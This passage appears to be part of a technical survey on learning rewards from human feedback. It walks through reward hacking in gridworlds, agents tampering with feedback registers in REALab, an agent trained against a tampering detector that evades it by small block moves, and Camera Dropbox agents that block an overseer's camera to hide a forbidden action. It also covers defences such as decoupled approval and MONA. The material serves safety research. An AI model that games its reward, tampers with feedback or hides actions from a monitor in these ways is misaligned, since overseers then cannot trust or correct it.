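Knox and Stone's gridworld uses α = 0.2. If a step has a single feature equal to 1, each update moves the prediction a fifth of the way to the label, so five rewards of +1 raise it from 0 to 0.67. The features of neighbouring cells overlap slightly, so praise in one cell also raises the prediction for the next cell a little.

Other experiments show the person two records of behaviour, τ₁ and τ₂, and ask which is better. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of choosing τ₁ depends on the difference between the two returns:

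$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\hat r(\tau_1)-\hat r(\tau_2)]}}$$

Here r̂(τ) is the sum of predicted rewards over the record, discounted if the task uses discounting. Fitting the model means adjusting r̂ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of −log P over those choices. If the model gives the two records returns of 3 and 2, it predicts a 73 per cent probability that the person will choose the first. The loss, −log P, is 0.31 if the person chooses the first and 1.31 if they choose the second. If they choose the second, training lowers the first return relative to the second.

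A comparison depends only on the total reward of each record, so the program must work out how to divide each total among the steps, and many divisions may fit. Comparisons between equally long records also leave a constant undetermined, since adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change the result. In a task that ends at the goal, however, this constant can change the best policy, because the agent collects it at every step until it reaches the goal.

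### Praise on the way to the goal

People who train agents tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had taught an agent to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five had given more reward than punishment in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still gave more reward than punishment.

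This is a problem for an agent that adds up praise over time. If a route returns to its starting point and earns more praise than punishment on the way, the agent can repeat it forever. An earlier paper by the same pair, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the "positive circuits" problem and linked it to high discount factors.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every correct move, including the last one, which reaches the goal and ends the episode. An agent in the cell next to the goal can finish for a reward of 1. It can also step back, receive a punishment of p, step forward again for another +1, and repeat. Going round forever is worth

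$$\frac{-p+\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The loop is therefore the better choice unless p is at least γ + γ² − 1.

| γ | Punishment needed for stepping back |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 |

If a trainer praises good moves and ignores bad ones, a far-sighted agent will never finish the task. The trainer is using praise to tell the agent that a move was right. Knox and Stone note that participants' descriptions of their methods support a similar rule, under which a move earns +1 if it follows the intended route and −1 otherwise.

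#### The gridworld experiment

Knox and Stone tested the effect of discounting in a grid of 30 cells where the shortest route to the goal takes 19 moves. They asked participants recruited online to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible. The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds, and the session ended after five visits to the goal or 300 steps. Between moves, the program recalculated the values of all the cells about 40 times. The robot therefore acted almost optimally for the current reward model, so any failure to reach the goal was due to the objective rather than the planning.

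The analysis covered 42 participants, with seven to ten at each of five discount factors. Success became less common as the discount factor rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) than at γ = 0.

The trainers partly adapted their feedback to the discount factor. At γ = 0 all of them gave mostly praise, while at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave mostly punishment, as they would need to according to the table above. At every discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than those that did. But 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward, which would trap an agent at γ = 1. Half of the trainers who mostly punished their robots also created such a loop.

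Knox and Stone also took 19 reward models that people had trained on the car task and varied only the discount factor. At γ = 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top of the hill. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them led to the same result. The agents collected more predicted approval as their performance fell. However, these people had trained an agent with γ = 0, so they had no reason to adapt their feedback to a far-sighted agent.

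#### Removing the reason to avoid the goal

Setting γ to 0 removes the problem, and Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learning for current applications. In the other remedy they tested, the agent goes back to the start when it reaches the goal, and all later approval still counts towards its return. In the example above, an agent that follows the route now receives +1 on every move indefinitely. The loop gives +1 on only half of its moves, so it is worse even if the trainer never punishes stepping back.

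With this change, robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. More praise no longer went with failure. Three further tests show what each remedy gives up:

- Knox and Stone blocked the usual route just before the goal. Of the robots that had trained successfully, 9 of 19 with γ = 0.99 found another way, as did one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and one of 12 with γ = 1. None with a lower discount factor did. A short-sighted agent learns which moves earn praise, but it doesn't learn where those moves lead.
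- A different planner updated mainly the values of cells near the robot, as Q-learning also does. The median time to reach the goal for the first time rose from 70 steps to 250. Unvisited cells kept their starting value of 0, while praise raised the values of cells the robot already knew, so it tended to stay among them.
- On a grid with a pit closer than the goal, and with episodes that ended at either, the weaker planner reached the goal ten times more often than the near-optimal one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the loops.

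The second test matters most for other gridworld experiments because many of them use Q-learning or a similar algorithm. Letting the agent continue after it reaches the goal changes the best policy, but a learner that updates only locally may still not find the new one.

### A model that rewards standing on one tomato

People gave the feedback in Knox and Stone's experiments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a program instead in its tomato experiments. The program compares whole episodes by their true return and chooses between them with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The learned reward still goes wrong, even though the program makes only some random mistakes and has no consistent bias.

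The board is a variant of Tomato Watering with nine tomatoes and episodes of 100 steps. The agent earns true reward only on its first visit to each tomato. One agent learned its reward entirely from comparisons between pairs of episodes, asking about the pairs on which its five reward models disagreed most. The experimenters examined it after 1,800 comparisons. In many of them, the preferred episode was the one that visited more tomato cells. The learned model therefore gave reward every time the agent entered a tomato cell, and the agent stayed on a single tomato.

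Suppose the episodes in the data pass over each tomato at most once. A reward of 1 for the first visit to a tomato then fits the comparisons exactly as well as a reward of 1 for any visit. The two rules differ only in episodes where the agent lingers. If it spends 90 steps on one tomato, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 90, while a tour of all nine tomatoes gets 9 under both. An optimiser will find the behaviour on which the two rules differ most, because the wrong rule gives that behaviour the highest reward.

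The paper describes this as a case of means treated as ends. It reports that performance kept falling and recovering as more comparisons arrived. One likely reason is that the comparisons come largely from the agent's recent behaviour, so the judge can mark down lingering only after the agent has started doing it.

### Repairing a reward that is mostly right

The repair method in the same paper, Preference-Based Reward Repair, begins with a reward function that a designer has written by hand. It learns a correction g, and trains the agent on the sum:

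$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

On the tomato board, the designer's reward is already correct for first visits to tomatoes. Its only error is the false reward at the sprinkler, where an agent trained on the unrepaired reward gets stuck.

In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward, then runs the agent and a reference policy 19 times each. On this board, the reference policy visits only three of the tomatoes. The judge compares every agent episode with every reference episode, making 361 comparisons. The program then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

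#### Lowering the loser

A comparison that contradicts the reward function doesn't show which reward to change. Suppose the agent spends 90 steps at the sprinkler for an observed return of 90, the reference policy visits three tomatoes for a return of 3, and the judge prefers the reference policy. The program could reverse the ranking by adding more than 29 to the reward for each of those three tomatoes, or by cutting the sprinkler's reward from 1 to less than 0.03 per step.

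The method favours cutting. It sorts the comparisons into D⁺, where the designer's original reward agrees with the judge, and D⁻, where it does not. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{D^+}{\text{mean}}\,[\,g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\,]+\lambda_2\,\underset{D^-}{\text{mean}}\,[\,g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\,]$$

L_pref is the ordinary comparison loss. The second term discourages any correction to episodes that the original reward already ranked properly. The third term discourages corrections to the winner when the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, which makes the loser the easiest to correct. Both penalties fade as agreements accumulate, so the method can still correct a reward that is too low.

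When the experimenters removed the two penalties, the program raised the reward along the reference policy's route. The agent then went to the same three tomatoes and never explored the other side of the board. Lowering the reward for the losing side of each comparison avoids this, because places nobody has compared keep their original reward and the agent goes on to try them.

A small example in the paper shows how many comparisons this can save. An agent chooses once among n cells. The designer's reward ranks a bad cell first and the truly best cell second, while the reference policy always picks the cell that is truly second best. One comparison pushes the bad cell below the reference policy's choice, and the agent then picks the best cell. If the program compared random pairs instead, it would need n/2 comparisons on average before one included the bad cell.

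#### How well the repair works

The experimenters tested the method on the tomato board and on simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. After two rounds of correction, it did better than every competing method in all but the traffic simulation, where it matched learning from comparisons alone. Each method was run with nine random seeds, and no competing method did significantly better than this one once the comparisons had begun.

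Some of this advantage comes from the designer's reward, which means the program doesn't have to learn what tomatoes are worth. The reward can't explain all of it, because Residual Reward Modeling, the method that stalled at the sprinkler, started from the same reward but lacked the reference policy and the two penalties. Adding the penalties to that method did not close the gap on the tomato board.

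Further tests on that board varied the starting point and the judge:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reference policy replaced with a random one | Little change |
| Designer's reward penalises three of the nine tomatoes | Near-optimal in the end, after more comparisons |
| Designer's reward replaced with a random network | Never near-optimal |
| Judge's choices slightly noisier | No effect |
| Judge's noise doubled, so 90 per cent accuracy on a pair falls to 75 | Worse performance |

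The reference policy can be poor because it is used as a contrast. However, a false state can go uncorrected if it is better than anything the reference policy does. In another of the paper's small examples, the first correction sends the agent to a cell that is better than the reference policy's choice but not the best. Every later comparison agrees with the reward function, so the program leaves that function unchanged.

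The paper's guarantee has the same limit. If the judge makes no errors, compares every relevant pair and judges each episode by how far it falls short of the best possible, the agent's policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. This rules out a policy that goes to the sprinkler, but not one that goes to a mediocre cell. In the insulin simulation, performance eventually got worse when the agent trained on the repaired reward for much longer than it had during the repair, so a reward can satisfy every comparison and still have errors that can be exploited with further optimisation.

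### Judging behaviour that has not happened

With both tomato methods, a judge can object only after an agent has misbehaved. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) instead invent behaviour and ask for a judgement of it before deploying the agent. This is a form of the decoupled feedback in Everitt and colleagues' theory, since the agent learns about a state without visiting it.

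The method first learns from random exploration how the environment responds to actions. It then composes imaginary episodes for a person to label step by step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and the predicted reward is the average of three fixed values, weighted by the probability of each label. In every round, the method looks for four kinds of episode:

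- episodes on which the networks disagree most
- episodes with the highest predicted reward, which may expose behaviour the model overrates
- episodes with the lowest predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- episodes least like those the person has already labelled

The second kind of query is a direct search for states that the approval model wrongly endorses. On the tomato board, it would probably show an agent standing on one tomato for the whole episode. The person could then label most of those steps neutral before any agent had learned to stand there.

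To keep the episodes recognisable, the method maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where J scores how well an episode fits one of the four descriptions, p is its probability under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic it must be.

#### The goal and the trap

One experiment uses a square in which the agent can move in any direction, so it isn't a gridworld, but it has the same elements. The goal is near the lower left corner and a trap is near the upper right. During training, the agent starts at the lower left and seldom gets near the trap. In the test, it starts at the upper right and must go around the trap to reach the goal. The simulated user always labels positions correctly.

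Reddy and colleagues compared their method with two others that could request feedback only on states the agent had visited. In one, the agent followed the current reward model, and in the other it moved at random. Neither method produced a reward model that identified any unsafe states, and their agents fell into the trap in 75 per cent of test runs. Their models also wrongly classified movement up and to the right past the goal as good. The model trained on imagined episodes identified every unsafe state, rarely classified a neutral or unsafe state as good, and produced an agent that never entered the trap.

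The experimenters chose the starting positions to make questions about visited places useless, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about other tasks. A method that asked about random positions across the whole square also learned to classify them, but needed more labels. In this task, therefore, the learner had to be able to ask about unvisited places, and choosing the questions carefully reduced the number of labels it needed.

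The value of λ mattered for the same reason. In the square, the method worked with λ = 0, which let an imagined episode jump straight to the trap. It was not expected to work if every episode had to be one the agent could carry out from its usual start. In a car-racing video game, where training and testing conditions were similar, realistic episodes gave the best results. Unrealistic images can also be hard for a person to label, though not for a simulated user.

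Another limit of imagined episodes is that the agent may enter dangerous places during the random exploration in the first stage. Reddy and colleagues reply that designers can reuse the resulting model of the environment for many tasks, or build the model from safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

### Correcting a model with negative examples

A program can also look for its own errors without asking anyone. For example, in a simple video game, small figures enter from the left, and the player saves them by drilling through the obstacles in their way. A yellow bar at the top grows each time one escapes. The player can also kill a figure by blowing it up, which makes a large yellow frowning face appear over the bar.

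A reward model trained on recordings of good play learned to base its rewards mainly on yellow at the top of the screen. In the recordings, this yellow indicated success as reliably as a figure escaping did. But the frowning face produced an even higher reward, so an agent trained with the model blew up every figure.

The agent's highest-scoring moments looked nothing like those in the recordings, and a classifier could tell the two sets apart almost immediately. To correct the problem, the program added the agent's high-scoring images to the training data as examples of no reward and fitted a new model. An agent trained on the new model saved nearly all the figures, and its high-scoring moments were hard to distinguish from the recordings.

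This procedure assumes that when the agent succeeds in an unfamiliar way, the success is false. If the agent had found a better way to save the figures, the program would have labelled that as worthless too. The program can guard against this by keeping both models and training the agent to do well under whichever gives the lower score, which also produced near-optimal play in this game.

A later rerun tested what the corrected model had learned, using edited images in which the bar grew although nobody had escaped, or somebody escaped while the bar stayed still. The model's response to bar growth alone was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it, and its response to an escape without bar growth stayed near 0. Adding up to 720 negative examples made no difference. The correction had taught the model to reject explosions, but the model still based reward on the bar.

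The probable explanation is that escapes and bar movements always occur together in real play, so no negative example can separate them. As few as 40 positive examples that did separate them, edited images of an escape with a frozen bar, raised the response to escapes. In the same test, the response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191, although no image of the bar alone had been labelled negative. Making the edited images required someone who already knew that the bar was irrelevant.

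### A grid where learned feedback works

An agent trained on a learned reward does not always learn the wrong behaviour. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, describe an eight-by-eight grid with three coins, a goal and a danger cell that the agent cannot leave. The agent should collect the coins and then go to the goal. An episode lasts 50 steps, and each move goes in the intended direction 91 per cent of the time.

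A simulated person gives one score at the end of each episode, from 0 to 3 in one version and from 0 to 5 in another. The scores come from a model fitted to a simple rule. Ending in the danger cell earns 0, each coin raises the score by a level, and collecting all three coins and reaching the goal earns the maximum.

The learner assumes that the probability of score i, out of K possible scores, is

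$$P(y=i)=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}e^{w_j\cdot\phi(\tau)}}$$

where φ(τ) is a list of seven facts about the episode and w_i is a set of weights to learn. After each episode, the program refits the weights and trains the agent to maximise the expected score. Over 20 runs of 6,000 episodes, the agents learned the optimal policy. Replacing some scores with random ones slowed them down.

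The seven facts explain much of this success. Four describe the final cell: its distance from the goal, its distance from the danger cell, whether it is the goal, and whether it is the danger cell. The other three record whether the agent collected each coin. Returning to a coin or standing on it changes none of these facts, so the model cannot learn to reward lingering. The tomato model had to learn from comparisons that only the first visit counts, whereas here the experimenters built that into the description of an episode.

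Scoring whole episodes also removes the loops that trapped Knox and Stone's agents. The expected score can't exceed 3 or 5 however long the agent wanders, so the agent can't accumulate approval from one step to the next.

Other assumptions make the task even easier. The learner knows the probability of every move's outcome, so it can train on simulated episodes. Because the simulated person's scores come from exactly the family of models that the learner fits, enough varied data will lead to the right weights. Elahi and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate.

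The proof also relies on optimism, which means adding a bonus to estimated scores so that the agent tries uncertain behaviour. The practical version adds 10/√n after n episodes and caps the result at the maximum score. At any given time, the bonus is the same for every possible episode, so it affects the agent's choices only through the cap. In the version with scores up to 3, estimates of 2 and 3 are both capped at 3 until about the hundredth episode, after which the agent prefers the higher estimate. The bonus therefore encourages some early variety but doesn't direct the agent towards particular cells it knows little about.

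The noise tests cover only random scores. If a person consistently gave the highest score for stopping beside the danger cell, the program could learn that mistaken preference quite accurately, because the seven facts include the distance to the cell.

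## Experiments that train on approval instead of ordinary reward

Knox and Stone's robots avoided the goal because they added up approval over time, and setting the discount factor to 0 removed the problem. An agent trained this way takes whichever action earns the most approval immediately. It can still carry out a long task if the overseer judges each action by where it is likely to lead, which is called foresight approval. But it gets no credit in training for setting up a larger reward later, for example by blocking a sensor.

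Researchers have tested two versions of this idea in environments where an agent can get more reward by tampering. Decoupled approval stops an action from inflating its own score. MONA adds foresight approval to the ordinary reward for each step and trains the agent on the sum, one step at a time.

### Decoupled approval

Ignoring the future does not help if a single action is enough to tamper. Suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone. The overseer gives a score of 1 for leaving it alone and 0 for pressing it, but pressing adds 10 to the next score. The agent receives 1 for leaving the button alone and 10 for pressing it, so it learns to press it.

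In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues change which action the overseer scores. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It takes one, a, and asks the overseer about the other, the query k. The agent uses the answer to update only the probability of k. Everitt and colleagues' decoupled feedback separates states instead of actions, letting an agent learn about one state while in another.

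Suppose the agent presses the button with probability p. The answer to any query is then too high by 10 in a fraction p of cases. On average, queries about leaving the button alone return 1 + 10p and queries about pressing it return 10p, so the average for leaving it alone is higher by 1 whatever the value of p.

For a policy with adjustable parameters θ, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s),\qquad \tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c(s')$$

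Here δ(s, k) is the overseer's true approval of the query, s′ is the state that the action a leads to, and c(s′) is the corruption in that state. Because the agent draws a and k independently, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c(s')]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)]$$

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so a bonus that every query shares cannot raise them all. On average, the agent therefore receives the same update it would have received without any corruption, although the corruption still makes individual updates noisier.

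Q-learning needs a further correction because its table keeps the effects of feedback from earlier policies. When the agent presses the button often, it also asks about pressing often, so the entry for pressing gets most of its updates while scores are inflated. The entry for leaving gets most of its updates while scores are accurate. To compensate, the method divides the size of each update by the probability of the query, so actions the agent seldom asks about get larger updates.

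Uesato and colleagues ran an equivalent of the button example 100 times from random starting values. With the correction, decoupled Q-learning valued the right action more highly on over 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in only 15 runs, and Q-learning on undecoupled approval did so in none. They also generated 1,000 small random environments with corruption larger than the true rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient learner earned at least 80 per cent of the approver's own return in every environment, while the undecoupled version did so in 35 per cent of them.

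#### When corruption depends on the question

The proof assumes that tampering raises the score of every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations. It fails when an action mainly raises the score of queries about that same action, such as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good.

Suppose pressing the button adds 10 only to answers about pressing. If the agent presses with probability p, queries about pressing average 10p, while queries about leaving stay at 1. Training therefore raises p when it is above 10 per cent, because pressing then gets the higher average feedback, and lowers p when it is below 10 per cent. This fits the paper's suggestion that some protection may survive a weaker assumption if such actions are rare enough at each step.

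As in Everitt and colleagues' version, decoupling does not correct an overseer's honest mistakes, which are errors in δ rather than in c. It also makes the overseer's job harder, because they must judge what an action would have led to without seeing anyone take it.

### Tampering with blocks in REALab

To test the method with neural networks, the team used *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a three-dimensional simulation that stores each feedback value in a "register", as the distance between two blocks along one axis. At every step, the program that supplies feedback moves one block to show the new value. An agent that pushes this block corrupts the feedback until the next step. If it pushes the other one, the base block, all later readings are wrong, because the program still measures from the base block's original position.

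In the main task, the agent gathers small apples worth 1 each in a large room. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples first. The approval came from a network trained on the task with secure access to the true reward. This network had no information about tampering and did not penalise it. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the register was ever wrong by more than 10.

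| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
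| Secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure access had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate is a measure of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient learner had the same rate.

Most of the fall in tampering came with the change from ordinary reward to approval, before decoupling was added. That change shortened the agent's horizon, but it also in effect gave the agent the best move, because the approval came from a network that had already solved the task. Decoupling, whose effect is easier to isolate, lowered tampering by 14 percentage points for Q-learning and 12 for policy gradients. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the rates for approval learners differed by less than 3 points between runs. The gain in true return for policy gradients, from 13.4 to 13.7, is too small to distinguish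 from chance.

The undecoupled approval learners tampered when a register lay on their way to the apples, but they did not go out of their way to reach one. Uesato and colleagues conclude that short-sighted training may be enough by itself to prevent tampering if every opportunity to tamper is far from the route the overseer approves of. In a second task, where the approval network had learned to avoid tampering, the approval learners each tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, and decoupling made no visible difference.

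The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time. This agent tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

### MONA

Decoupled approval asks the overseer about actions that may never happen. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the usual arrangement, in which the agent receives a score for the action it takes. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state the agent should choose

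$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,[\,r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\,]$$

where r^I is the ordinary reward for that step and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later on. Nothing that happens after the step counts towards the action's score.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to obtain the false reward. In terms of causal influence diagrams, the objective no longer includes any path from an action to a later reward. The agent can still gain by influencing its immediate reward or approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that people can detect and prevent a hack within one step more easily than one spread over many.

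The paper also proves two results about performance. If r^A equals the expected future return under the best policy, the one-step agent follows the best policy. If r^A equals the future return under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at every step. Both results concern the reward used in the formula, so if that reward is false, they guarantee good performance on the false reward.

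### Camera Dropbox

The gridworld in the MONA paper comes from a thought experiment in Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). A robot pushes blocks into a hole and receives a tiny penalty for every step. Its programmer wants only one block in the hole, and a camera stops the robot after detecting the first block going in. The robot can push a block in front of the camera and then keep pushing blocks into the hole.

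In a later programmed version, *Toy model of the AI control problem animated version*, the robot's behaviour changed with its planning depth. At depth 20, the robot blocked the camera and pushed all the blocks into the hole. By depth 45, it could find the most efficient plan from any starting position, even when that plan required deceiving the camera.

Camera Dropbox is a smaller version on a 4 × 4 board with two boxes. The hole is in the bottom left corner, and the camera looks along the bottom row from the right. If the camera detects a box entering the hole, the episode ends. The observed reward is 1 for each box in the hole, while the true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Every step costs 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent starts in a random position from which it can push both boxes into the hole.

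Suppose that the honest plan takes 10 steps and the plan that blocks the camera takes 20 (the step counts are invented).

| Plan | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Block the camera, then push in both | 1.80 | −0.20 |

The second box is worth the detour unless it takes 100 extra steps, which is twice the length of an episode. An agent that plans over the whole episode should therefore block the camera whenever it can.

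To simulate an overseer, Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for the true reward and used its value in the next state as the approval. A state from which this policy needs n more steps has a value of 1 − 0.01n. If the agent is six steps from finishing, a move that follows the policy scores −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. A move towards blocking the camera that leaves the agent seven steps from finishing scores −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. The move towards blocking the camera earns slightly less approval, and the one-step agent gets no credit for the second box it would make possible.

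The protection stops the agent from preparing the exploit but not from making the last push. If a one-step agent found the first box already in the hole, the camera blocked and the second box one push away, that push would immediately earn an observed reward of 1, so the formula would favour it. The undecoupled learners in REALab similarly exploited opportunities they came across.

#### Results by horizon

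Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's planning horizon from one step to the whole episode. With exact approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often.

How far ahead the agent can safely plan depends on how long the hack takes. In another version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the setup. When it needed more boxes, it could plan further ahead before hacking appeared. Larger boards gave broadly similar results. A designer who does not know what hacks exist cannot determine a safe horizon this way, so the paper recommends a cautious estimate.

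A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best path and earns 91, while a two-step agent pursues an early reward and earns −91. For the same reason, a short horizon cannot rule out every long hack. An agent may take the first steps because they score well for some other reason, and the remaining steps may then fall within its horizon.

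The team repeated the comparison with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Over ten trials of each method, agents trained with ordinary reward learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA learned to push in one box. When MONA training started from a policy that always hacked, the agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took from scratch. So MONA doesn't work merely by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

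#### Results by noise

An overseer's predictions will contain errors, so the experimenters added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even with heavy noise, they found a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

Noise hurts a one-step agent so much because a step towards finishing and a step away from it differ in approval by only 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is five times as large, so it often reverses their order. A longer horizon helps because it can include the reward of 1 for the box itself.

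Farquhar and colleagues also tried removing approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval (a standard deviation of 0.9). They take this as support for their view that the short horizon makes the agent safe and approval makes it competent. Very noisy approval may also make hacking easier. An error of 0.9 is nearly as large as the reward for a box, so it can result in false approval of a position with a blocked camera. From there, the rest of the hack may be short enough to fall within the agent's horizon.

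These errors were random and unrelated to the hack. The experiment derived its initial approval signal from the true reward, which already penalises the second box, and did not include an overseer who consistently overrates one kind of position.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with a learned approval model. The model consists of two classifiers trained on examples of a time step, a state and an action. One predicts the probability that the episode will turn out as intended, and the other predicts the probability that it will end in a hack. The approval is the difference:

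$$r^A=P(\text{intended})-P(\text{hack})$$

An action with a 70 per cent chance of leading to the intended result and a 20 per cent chance of leading to a hack would score 0.5. The classifiers were simple logistic models, and some versions rescaled their outputs so that the predicted probabilities better matched observed frequencies.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
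| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the MONA team released, so they confirm what those data contain but do not independently replicate the training. Only the last row is a new result, from a run with a one-step horizon, 512 training examples for the classifiers and 1,536 training steps for the agent.

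Heath's 1,536 steps amount to only about 31 episodes at the maximum length of 50 steps. The original runs lasted about a million steps, some 650 times as long. Heath's other runs used between 768 and 3,072 steps, and most settings were run only once, so it is unknown how much the results would change with another random seed.

The reported true return of −0.363 is what we would expect from an agent that mostly fails. An episode that reaches the time limit with no box in the hole scores −0.50. If 88.1 per cent of episodes ended like that, the other 11.9 per cent would need to average about 0.65 to produce the reported return. An episode scores that much when the agent pushes in one box in about 35 steps.

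Hacking in this grid takes a longer sequence of correct moves than the task itself. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole will hardly ever block the camera and push in two, whichever behavior is rewarded in training. The result fits an approval model that discourages hacking, but it also fits one from which the agent learns almost nothing. Heath makes this point too, and notes that longer training could lead to either competence or hacking. A comparison with ordinary PPO after the same 1,536 steps would help distinguish these explanations. If PPO also produced no hacking, the absence of hacking in the approval-trained agent would not be evidence that the approval model discourages it.

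The construction also requires labelled examples of the hack. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer cannot recognise the hack, and such an overseer could not supply the labels for the second classifier.

### Whether approval brings long-term incentives back

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that foresight approval may reintroduce the incentives that short-sighted training removes. To approve of an action, a person imagines where it leads and judges the imagined result. If they misjudge the result, they reward the first step towards it. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book and its supervisor reads the first paragraph. The supervisor approves, foreseeing that the book will sell well but not that it will be propaganda for AI. Filan put this objection to Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in a June 2025 podcast interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*.

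The grid from the break-even calculation, with a goal worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, shows when the objection applies. Suppose the overseer scores each move by its exact long-term value but mistakenly adds a bonus a to the move that enters the false cell. The bonus affects a one-step agent on its way to the goal only if its route passes beside that cell. With five moves left, the correct move scores 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.15. Stepping onto the cell delays the goal by two moves, so it scores 10 × 0.95⁶ + a = 7.35 + a. If a is above 0.79, the agent enters the cell and then keeps stepping off and back on.

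This is the same break-even point as for a far-sighted agent, but the cell no longer attracts the agent from a distance. If the route doesn't pass beside the cell, no bonus is large enough to divert the agent.

If the overseer mistakenly believes that the cell is worth *a* on every visit and values every move accordingly, moves towards the cell score highest from the start whenever *a* is above 0.79. By MONA's result about ideal approval, the one-step agent then does exactly what a far-sighted agent would do with the false reward, because the overseer has already done the planning that short-sighted training removes from the agent.

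Defenders of approval training reply that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. A person watching the boat in CoastRunners would not approve of it turning back towards the same boosts, even though a programmer mistakenly rewarded collecting them. Critics answer that the same person, watching just as closely, could have withheld the reward. They add that nobody can judge a single action in an unfamiliar strategy without predicting its outcome, so useful approval must rely on predictions that can be wrong.

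Lindner accepted that a policy could be optimal under MONA and still carry out a bad long-term plan, but argued that training is unlikely to find it. Training moves the agent towards whatever scores slightly better now, and the first steps of a hack usually look odd to an overseer who doesn't see their purpose. If those steps score even a little below sensible actions, training will move the agent away from them.

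Filan offered a case in which small steps lead the wrong way. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves its overseer slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer expects to rate it highly later, takes that as a sign of success, and rates it highly now. Training then favours chemicals with a stronger effect. Lindner did not dispute the example and described it as outcome reward leaking into the approval.

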